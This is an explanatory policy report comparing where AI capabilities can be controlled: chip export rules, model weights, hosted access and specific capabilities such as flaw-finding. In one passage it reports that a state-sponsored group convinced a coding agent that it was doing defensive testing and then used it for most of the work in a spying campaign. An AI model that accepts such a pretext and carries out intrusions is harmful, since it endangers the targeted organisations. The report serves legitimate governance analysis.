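# Where to control AI capabilities: chips, model weights, access or specific capabilities

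## At which points can AI capabilities be controlled?

Governments and AI companies limit what people can do with AI at four points. Hardware controls restrict the chips that train and run AI models. Weight controls restrict the files that hold a finished model. Access controls limit who may use a model that stays on its provider's servers. Capability controls are meant to withhold particular abilities, such as writing attack software or helping to design a pathogen, while leaving the model's other abilities available to everyone.

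The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In June 2026 it also used export law to restrict access to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

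*Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines model weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. They hold what the model has learned. Training means setting those numbers by running vast amounts of data through the model, and inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Inference for all of a model's users together usually costs many times more than training did, but one user can do a great deal of it on modest equipment. Most people use a model without handling its weights. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, either in an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send the requests and collect the answers.

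### One capability, from the chip factory to the break-in

The ability to find software flaws is a useful example to follow through these layers, because defenders and attackers both want it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that a new Anthropic model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its own guesses. One run found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost under $50, and the whole search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000.

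AI capabilities can first be controlled through **chips**. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traced the supply chain and found very few companies in it. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan uses them to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. These firms and the governments with authority over them can control the supply of chips, and governments usually do so by requiring export licences.

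Buyers then install the chips in a **data centre**, often one that rents computing power to other companies. The owner can cut off a customer, and a government can tell the owner whom to refuse. Under a US rule of November 2026, data centres need a licence to use advanced chips for "significant" computing on behalf of companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the US and China together account for about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, which leaves most other governments with little to control at this stage.

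During **training**, the developer has control. A government can require it to report large training runs. The developer can also try to make a model bad at something. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of OpenAI removing violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. For finding software flaws, there is no such obvious material to remove. Carlini and colleagues did not explicitly train their model to do it. The skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. It also emerged abruptly. An earlier Anthropic model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while the new one did so 181 times.

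Training produces a file of **weights**. As long as only the developer has this file, control means guarding it against hackers and insiders and deciding whether to publish it. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or help.

A developer that keeps the weights can sell **hosted access**, which lets it check identities, admit only vetted customers and close accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the general public with safeguards, and Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The company has kept this arrangement, and since November 2026 organisations have applied for the current Mythos through verification programmes, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos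 5.2* (2026).

The provider can also act on a **single request**. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers looked for requests about cyberattacks and passed them to a weaker model. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered any such fallback, but some of the requests that did were harmless. Requests are hard to judge because they seldom reveal their purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a Chinese state-sponsored group in 2025 convinced an Anthropic coding agent that it was doing defensive security testing, then used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against some thirty organisations.

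The last point of control is **use in the world**, where AI companies have little say. The people who maintain the software can fix the flaw, network owners can install the fix, and the police can go after the intruder. That spying campaign succeeded against only a small number of its targets, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks known so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. But repair is slow, and when Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found.

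Anderljung and Hazell call the path from capability to harm to response the "Misuse Chain", and they count non-AI inputs among the capabilities. Someone who designs a toxin with AI still needs the ingredients, which are restricted by export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An intruder exploiting a software flaw needs little more than a computer and a connection, so there is no physical input to restrict at a late stage. Limiting harm from software flaws therefore depends more on controls at earlier stages or on the speed of repair.

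### What makes a stage a chokepoint

The idea behind much of this policy predates the current AI boom. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that global economic networks spread power unevenly. Businesses seeking efficiency route their dealings through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against others by monitoring what passes through (the panopticon effect) or by shutting them out (the chokepoint effect). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging service through which banks arrange international payments. By 2016 it connected some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and banks had no comparable alternative.

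A state can use a hub for control only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that permit the intended use. Farrell and Newman found that in internet communications, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no institutions that would let it demand that they exclude other states. When the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to act together. This is true of chips, where the crucial firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States.

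Sastry and colleagues approached the matter from the engineering side and asked why computing power is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. They named four properties:

- **Detectability.** Large-scale training and deployment need thousands of chips in big buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.
- **Excludability.** A chip is a physical object with limited capacity, and whoever has it can keep others off it. Data and algorithms have a "copy problem": once someone publishes them, anybody can pass them on at almost no cost.
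- **Quantifiability.** An inspector can count chips and measure their speed and memory.
- **Supply chain concentration.** A handful of companies dominate several of the steps, and newcomers take years to catch up.

They also scored the trained model, which corresponds to the weights. The table gives their ratings for computing power and weights, and extends the same scheme to hosted access and one capability.

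| Property | Computing power | Weights | Hosted access | Flaw-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | High for the host, low for outsiders | Medium in tests, low in use |
| Excludable | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Quantifiable | High | Low | High for volume, low for danger | Medium |
| Concentrated supply | High | High | High at the frontier | Falling |

Model weights rate poorly as a point of control because they are a file. Outsiders cannot see which computers are running a copy, and the file's size does not indicate how much harm it could do. Weights are rated "high" for concentration because few organisations could train a frontier model in early 2024. The rating does not measure how many people can hold a copy after a model's release, and Chinese companies have since taken the lead in releasing capable open-weight models.

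Hosted access looks much more like SWIFT. The provider can see the traffic and end it, so it can use both of Farrell and Newman's effects. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Volume is easy to measure because providers bill by it, but it is a poor proxy for danger when a serious flaw can cost less than $50 to find. The chokepoint also works only if users have no good substitute. In a joint British and American test that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed a simulated intrusion into a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

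Policymakers worry about capabilities themselves, but these fit the scheme worst. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws before it is released, although the model that Carlini and colleagues examined already scored close to the maximum on existing benchmarks. Once a model is in use, a defender's search for flaws looks the same as an attacker's until the defender writes a repair. And if the skill comes with general progress, every developer that makes such progress should expect its models to gain it, even if the developer didn't aim for it.

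The stages that are easiest to control lie furthest from the harm. Sastry and colleagues accept that regulators will need rules on deployment but think those rules alone are inadequate against the most severe risks. A regulator cannot reliably find every copy of a model, and a single small deployment might produce a pathogen design or a computer virus that then spreads by itself. They therefore want oversight of development as well, with computing power as the most practical point of control. They concede that this control is weak against small deployments and against specialised models that are dangerous without needing much computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and rejects chips as a permanent chokepoint, pointing to smuggling and to developers who do more with less hardware. The two positions are close, because chips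 can be a real chokepoint for some years and some purposes without being a permanent one.

### Three aims that point to different layers

Much of the argument over AI controls arises because people want different things from them. Some want to slow a rival state, some want to stop criminals or terrorists from misusing AI, and others want to protect a commercial lead.

Chatham House describes the purpose of the chip controls on China as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. Controlling hardware makes sense for that purpose, because a state that wants to compete at the frontier needs a lot of computing power, both to train models and to run them for an army or an economy. But a limit on chip shipments to another country will hardly affect a criminal who wants to break into a company's computers, because he can pay to use a model by the request.

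Fable and Mythos are an example of the second aim. Anthropic left the hardware and the underlying model unchanged and varied what users could request, based on their credentials and the content of the request. These are probably the best signs of whether someone is a defender or an attacker, if the two can be told apart at all.

The clearest example for the third aim is another of Fable 5's classifiers, which looked for distillation, or training a competing model on the answers of an existing one. The content of such requests can be entirely harmless, so they can be recognised, if at all, by their pattern and quantity. The defence therefore belongs at the access layer, together with keeping the weights secret. Anthropic justifies the measure on security grounds, arguing that rivals in authoritarian countries could release the copied abilities without safeguards. That may well be right, and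 either way the measure protects the company's lead.

Not all commercial interests favour restriction. Model developers protect their lead by preventing copying, but chipmakers protect theirs by selling more. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sorted the American debate into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. Supporters of control want to keep advanced AI within a small group of allies, while supporters of leverage would trade exports for concessions. Diffusion, which draws much of its support from business, means selling American technology abroad quickly, before Chinese suppliers establish themselves.

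Problems arise when a control designed for one purpose is used for another. The June 2026 directive reportedly responded to concern that people would misuse the model's ability to find flaws, but it restricted access by nationality, an approach suited to countering a rival state. Under its terms, a security team at a British hospital needed a licence, while an American criminal did not. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that governments could similarly use hardware controls introduced for safety to suppress commercial competitors.

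### Five tests for comparing the layers

Five standards matter most in judging these controls, and it helps to consider each separately because a control can do well by one and badly by another.

*Fit with misuse risk* is how closely a control's criterion for what it permits or forbids tracks harmful use. The criterion might be a chip's speed, a customer's nationality, a verified identity or the wording of a request. A chip threshold tracks the scale of computing, which is only loosely related to whether somebody will attack a hospital.

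*Resistance to circumvention* is the time, money and skill that a determined person needs to get the capability despite the control. The ways around a control differ by layer. People can smuggle chips or rent them abroad, steal weights, lie about who they are, or trick a model past its safeguards (jailbreaking). They can also distil a model or download a substitute. A control that stops only amateurs may still be worth having, as long as nobody relies on it to stop an intelligence service.

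*Reversibility* is how easily a mistake can be corrected. A host that discovers abuse can revoke access, tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that none of these measures works on copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned, or trained further, specifically to disable their safeguards. Chips fall in between, because the seller cannot easily recall them but they age. Restrictions also differ in reversibility, since it is easier to relax an over-cautious filter than to win back a lost market.

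*Effect on legitimate users* is the other half of what Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the risk that a restriction reduces good uses more than bad ones. They consider restrictions on capabilities justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and the intervention can be targeted. Restrictions vary widely in how much use they affect. Fable's classifiers affected fewer than one session in twenty, while the June directive, because of how Anthropic had to comply with it, affected every user of two models, including businesses and government users in allied countries.

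*Legal footing* relates to Farrell and Newman's point about institutions. A government may have power over a company but lack a law that fits the order it wants to give. Export law has been applied longest to goods shipped across a border. A hosted model stays in place while customers abroad send it questions, so treating its answers as exports requires a legal argument.

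## What do controls on chips and computing power achieve?

Export law fits chips better than anything else in AI because chips are physical goods that someone has to ship. American controls have helped keep China far behind the United States in computing power. Chinese companies have made up part of the difference by renting machines abroad, smuggling chips and building their own. The controls do very little to stop someone who needs only a few hundred chips.

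### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, sorts chips mainly by speed. It measures this by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 data-centre chip that is now the usual point of comparison, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The main threshold for control is 4,800. Chips above 1,600 are also controlled if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, which stops designers from avoiding the controls by splitting one powerful chip into several smaller ones.

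Whether a chip over the threshold needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under an arms embargo. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement applies at every destination outside the United States if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by taking delivery in another country. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to send it specified American items.

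Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only goods shipped from the US would not apply to them. The *foreign direct product rule* extends US licensing to certain items that companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. For example, when BIS listed two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries in October 2023, foundries (factories that make chips to other firms' designs) needed a licence to supply them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Foundries must also presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster report that the rule BIS issued in November 2026 left fewer ways to do that, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

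Other rules cover the machines that make chips. BIS expanded them in December 2024 to cover more equipment made outside the United States, as Cleary's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes. The Dutch government has also refused to let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. These limits work more slowly than a ban on chip sales, but they affect how many chips China can make for itself.

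The US has changed the thresholds several times since the first controls of 7 October 2022. At first the controls covered only chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. A year later, BIS extended the controls to these chips with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of only about 2,400 but very fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them. The US government required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them.

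In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it, including its controls on model weights, in November 2026.

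### What China may buy now

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed it would refuse licences to send high-performance AI chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some of these chips from 15 January (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

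The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has larger, faster memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the threshold at which chips become controlled, and more than six times that of the H20. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 remain barred because they perform at about 2.5 times the level of an H100, or about 40,000 TPP, which is nearly double the limit.

A seller has to meet several conditions to ship these chips to China. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each batch, according to the American law firm Pillsbury. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. The buyer has to show how it will keep the chips physically secure and stop unauthorised people from using them remotely. Because of the testing requirement, chips made in Taiwan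 enter the United States on their way to China, and the United States charges a tariff on them that it introduced at the same time for chips in this performance range.

These terms determine which applications can succeed, but the number of chips that reach China also depends on the Chinese government. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged large technology companies from buying Nvidia chips that American law allowed them to have.

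### Renting chips instead of buying them

For most of this period, a Chinese company could remotely use a chip that it wasn't allowed to own. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy American chips lawfully and rent them to a customer in Beijing.

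ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put the computing power that China rents abroad at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 of an H100 each, those chips are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. The two figures use different methods and cover different periods, but renting clearly mattered at least as much as China's best domestic chip.

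The forecast predates the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to bring remote access into line with existing controls on shipments. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years.

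BIS attached a condition to the chips rather than declaring computing services to be exports. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau a "significant volume" of computing power. A significant volume is more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. If a data centre takes on such customers only after its chips arrive, the owner or operator needs the licence. The rule still applies to a covered American chip inside a foreign-made server.

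Data centres and exporters have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, including owners hidden behind shell companies. This is harder than checking a delivery address. Those already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. BIS will review applications case by case. It is too early to tell what the rule has changed.

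The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running and the customer telling the truth.

The rule also now requires exporters to obtain a licence for ordinary sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A supplier therefore needs a licence to ship these chips to a Brazilian university, but can ship them to an American cloud company in Brazil by reporting the shipment.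 BIS used an "interim final" procedure that skips advance public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS has loosened controls elsewhere. Since July 2026, the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there have had licence-free access to advanced chips under a BIS rule.

### What 760 chips can do

The new threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 300 of the newer B200s. Horinger, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of roughly 81,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the threshold. The abandoned Diffusion rule had an exception for "low amounts of compute", which allowed each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The new threshold is less than half as high, though the comparison is rough because the exception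 covered shipments and not rentals.

To see what 760 chips could train, suppose that each performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and that the developer gets 40% of this in practice. Both numbers are reasonable. An H100's actual peak on 16-bit numbers is about 1% lower. Meta reported 38 to 43% when it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. Together the chips then perform

760 × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 3 × 10^17 operations a second.

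A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their models, would take a little over ten years on a single rented cluster at the threshold. Switching to 8-bit numbers can roughly double an H100's speed, which would shorten the run to about five years. The switch doesn't change the chip's TPP, because TPP multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. The threshold therefore does keep a single rented cluster from training a frontier model.

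Chip controls are less effective at limiting smaller training runs. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million hours of chip time on H800s. These chips calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly.

| Training run | Size | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold of 2023 | 10^26 operations | about 10 years |
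| Meta's largest Llama 3 model | 3.8 × 10^25 operations | about 4 years |
| A run of one-tenth the reporting threshold | 10^25 operations | about 1 year |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 2.79 million chip-hours | about 5 months |

DeepSeek's figure excludes the experiments before the final training run, so a newcomer would need more than five months. But V3 was among the best open-weight models of its day, and a developer who starts from a published model can skip most of this work. Further training on a narrow task usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

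Running a finished model takes even less computing power. At 8 bits per parameter, V3's 671 billion parameters fit on 16 H100s. A cluster at the threshold could run 47 copies at once, each answering many requests, which would be plenty for a hacking group or a fraud operation. The threshold makes sense for holding back a rival state's largest training runs, but it does little to limit what a criminal can do with an existing model.

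A customer might also spread its rentals over several data centres. Morrison Foerster explain that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which are networked by their operators to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. This should catch a company that tries to train one big model across several sites, since the sites would have to exchange data constantly. Unconnected sites that each run copies of a finished model would apparently count separately.

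### The gap in computing power

The best public estimate of a single large Chinese site comes from *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. Cottier and Bye bought satellite images of Horinger and counted the cooling units on and around its buildings. Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the coolers indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Moving fans and what looked like water vapour suggested that three of the four were already running.

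Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have filled those buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as their central estimate for Horinger. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

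They found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is a fair example of China's biggest data centres. It is a weaker guide to the national total, which would include thousands of smaller installations, imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, and the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Production figures support the same conclusion. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. They attribute much of this gap to export controls, which limit Huawei's options for increasing production. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially but think it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

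Nvidia was well ahead of Huawei before 2022, so the controls did not create the whole gap between the two companies. The controls' effect on China's computing power is easier to see. Without them, Chinese technology companies could have filled their own data centres with Nvidia's best chips, as American companies do. Instead, they rented the equivalent of a million H100s abroad, which is good evidence that they wanted far more computing power than they could get at home.

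### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all the chips were as powerful as H100s, 140,000 of them would exceed Horinger's present capacity by about 70%, while 10,000 would hardly have mattered. A range this wide makes it difficult to judge how well the controls are enforced.

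The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company. Johnson cites reports that its deals for Nvidia chips totalled $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), American authorities opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the company's chief executive.

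The government took much longer to act. On 10 November 2026, Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List and a Justice Department criminal investigation was continuing, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*. BIS filed the listing on 23 November. It covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and BIS will by default refuse licences to supply them.

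BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not find that a diversion had taken place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all applicable laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The case is therefore weak evidence about how many chips leak, but better evidence about how quickly the government acts, since the listing came some seventeen months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. A listing also does not bring back chips that a buyer already has.

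### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but there are too many sites to visit often. A trusted server could instead check a chip's location remotely by sending it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be, since no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most about 500 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

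As introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. Location verification needs secure keys, trustworthy servers near the approved sites, and someone to follow up when a chip stops responding. It would show inspectors where to look, which might have shortened an inquiry like the one into Megaspeed.

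Location checks cannot detect remote use. A company in Beijing may be using a chip that is correctly located in Malaysia, and only the data centre's customer records would reveal this. The checks would therefore help enforce the controls on shipments but add little to the November rule. They may also deter lawful buyers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, citing the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

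### Do controls breed substitutes?

Critics argue that chip controls are self-defeating, because a country that cannot buy chips will learn to make them. Huawei's record gives this some support. Besides the 910Cs, it had sold about 600,000 of the older 910B by March 2026, and it has brought forward its plans for new chips. It also builds systems that link large numbers of chips, which partly makes up for the weakness of each one. And when Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia chips, Huawei faces less competition for their orders.

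But we can't tell from the sales figures how many chips Huawei would have sold without the controls. China wanted independence from foreign suppliers anyway, and had set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American rules on AI chips. Some of Huawei's output also relied on foreign-made parts that got past the controls, so it wasn't all Chinese substitution for foreign chips. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips, although Huawei had been under American restrictions for years.

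Older export controls are only loosely comparable to the chip controls. Under the "China Rule" of 2007, the United States required licences for a list of otherwise unrestricted goods if they were meant for military use in China. Chinese companies could still import the same goods for civilian use, so most buyers had little reason to develop alternatives. The chip controls cover civilian uses as well, which gives China a much stronger incentive to find a substitute, but they also restrict the machines it would need to make one. Evidence on whether Chinese firms replaced the goods on the 2007 list could therefore overstate or understate how likely they are to replace the restricted chips.

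Limits on chip sales create demand for Huawei's products, while limits on chipmaking equipment hold down their supply. The United States has also tried to restrict the foreign market for these products. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using certain Ascend chips risked violating US export controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The limits on supply seem to have had the greater effect so far, since Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does.

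Selling H200s to China could take orders away from Huawei, but it would immediately add to China's computing power. An H200 calculates about 30% faster than an Ascend 910C, and a little over 80,000 of them would equal Horinger. Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so many of the H200s would add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips. The argument for selling becomes stronger if Huawei comes close to meeting demand, because each American chip would then be more likely to displace a Chinese one.

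## Can model weights be controlled?

A developer can keep a model's weights secret, and a government can require a licence to export them. Once the developer publishes the weights, neither can recover the copies that others have downloaded.

Model weights take great effort to produce, but they fit in a comparatively small file. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reportedly has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes a little over six hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. The copy works as well as the original. Running it is harder because the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. But those chips have less than a twentieth of the computing power that the November chip rule lets a data centre rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

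### Theft, transfer and publication

Weights can leave a developer in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy. An outsider or an employee can steal them, which is a matter for the developer's security team. The developer can transfer them to a customer, a partner or a buyer. Licensing suits that case fairly well, because a licensing office can check a known recipient and has a company to punish. The developer can also publish them, in which case the office has no specific recipient to check and can only allow or forbid the release as a whole.

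An approved transfer of model weights can easily lead to a leak. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. An official who approves a transfer to one customer is therefore relying on that customer's staff and computers to keep the weights secure.

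### The American rule on weights

The United States has put model weights on its export control list by name once, in January 2025, when BIS added entry 4E091 as part of the Diffusion rule. The entry covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies needed a licence to send them to most of the world, with an exception for recipients headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also listed requests from certain foreign companies for help training a model of this size as a warning sign for cloud providers.

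BIS excluded published weights from its controls. US export rules generally do not apply to information that anyone can freely obtain and share, and BIS judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for now. It also intended to exempt closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model.

An American company that had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a bank in Poland, which was not among the 18 allies, even under a strict confidentiality contract. It would not have needed a licence to post the weights on a public website, where anyone could have downloaded them, including the bank and a Chinese military laboratory. The control therefore dealt with deliberate transfer and gave developers a reason to guard their weights, but it did not restrict publication. It would also have covered fewer models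 whenever anyone in the world released a stronger open model, because American developers could then have exported closed models up to that level without a licence.

Nobody found out how well the AI Diffusion Rule worked, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce it. Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule two days later. The head of BIS also told his enforcement staff not to enforce it, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes.

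The entry remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), BIS sent the White House a final rule connected with the planned rescission on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the 2025 announcement was itself a rule, which an agency must submit to Congress. The GAO responded in May in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Pillsbury report that the GAO found the order not to enforce was a rule, and that BIS had not submitted it. The planned rescission was not a rule, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to carry it out.

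BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Until then, according to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts of the Diffusion rule still held. Commerce had already restricted access to two hosted models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this was possibly the first time it had treated a model itself as the controlled item, rather than its weights or source code.

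American developers no longer face a general licence requirement based on a model's size, but they still cannot send unpublished weights wherever they like. Unpublished technology with no entry of its own on the export control list can need a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List or if the technology might serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

### China's Announcement No. 48

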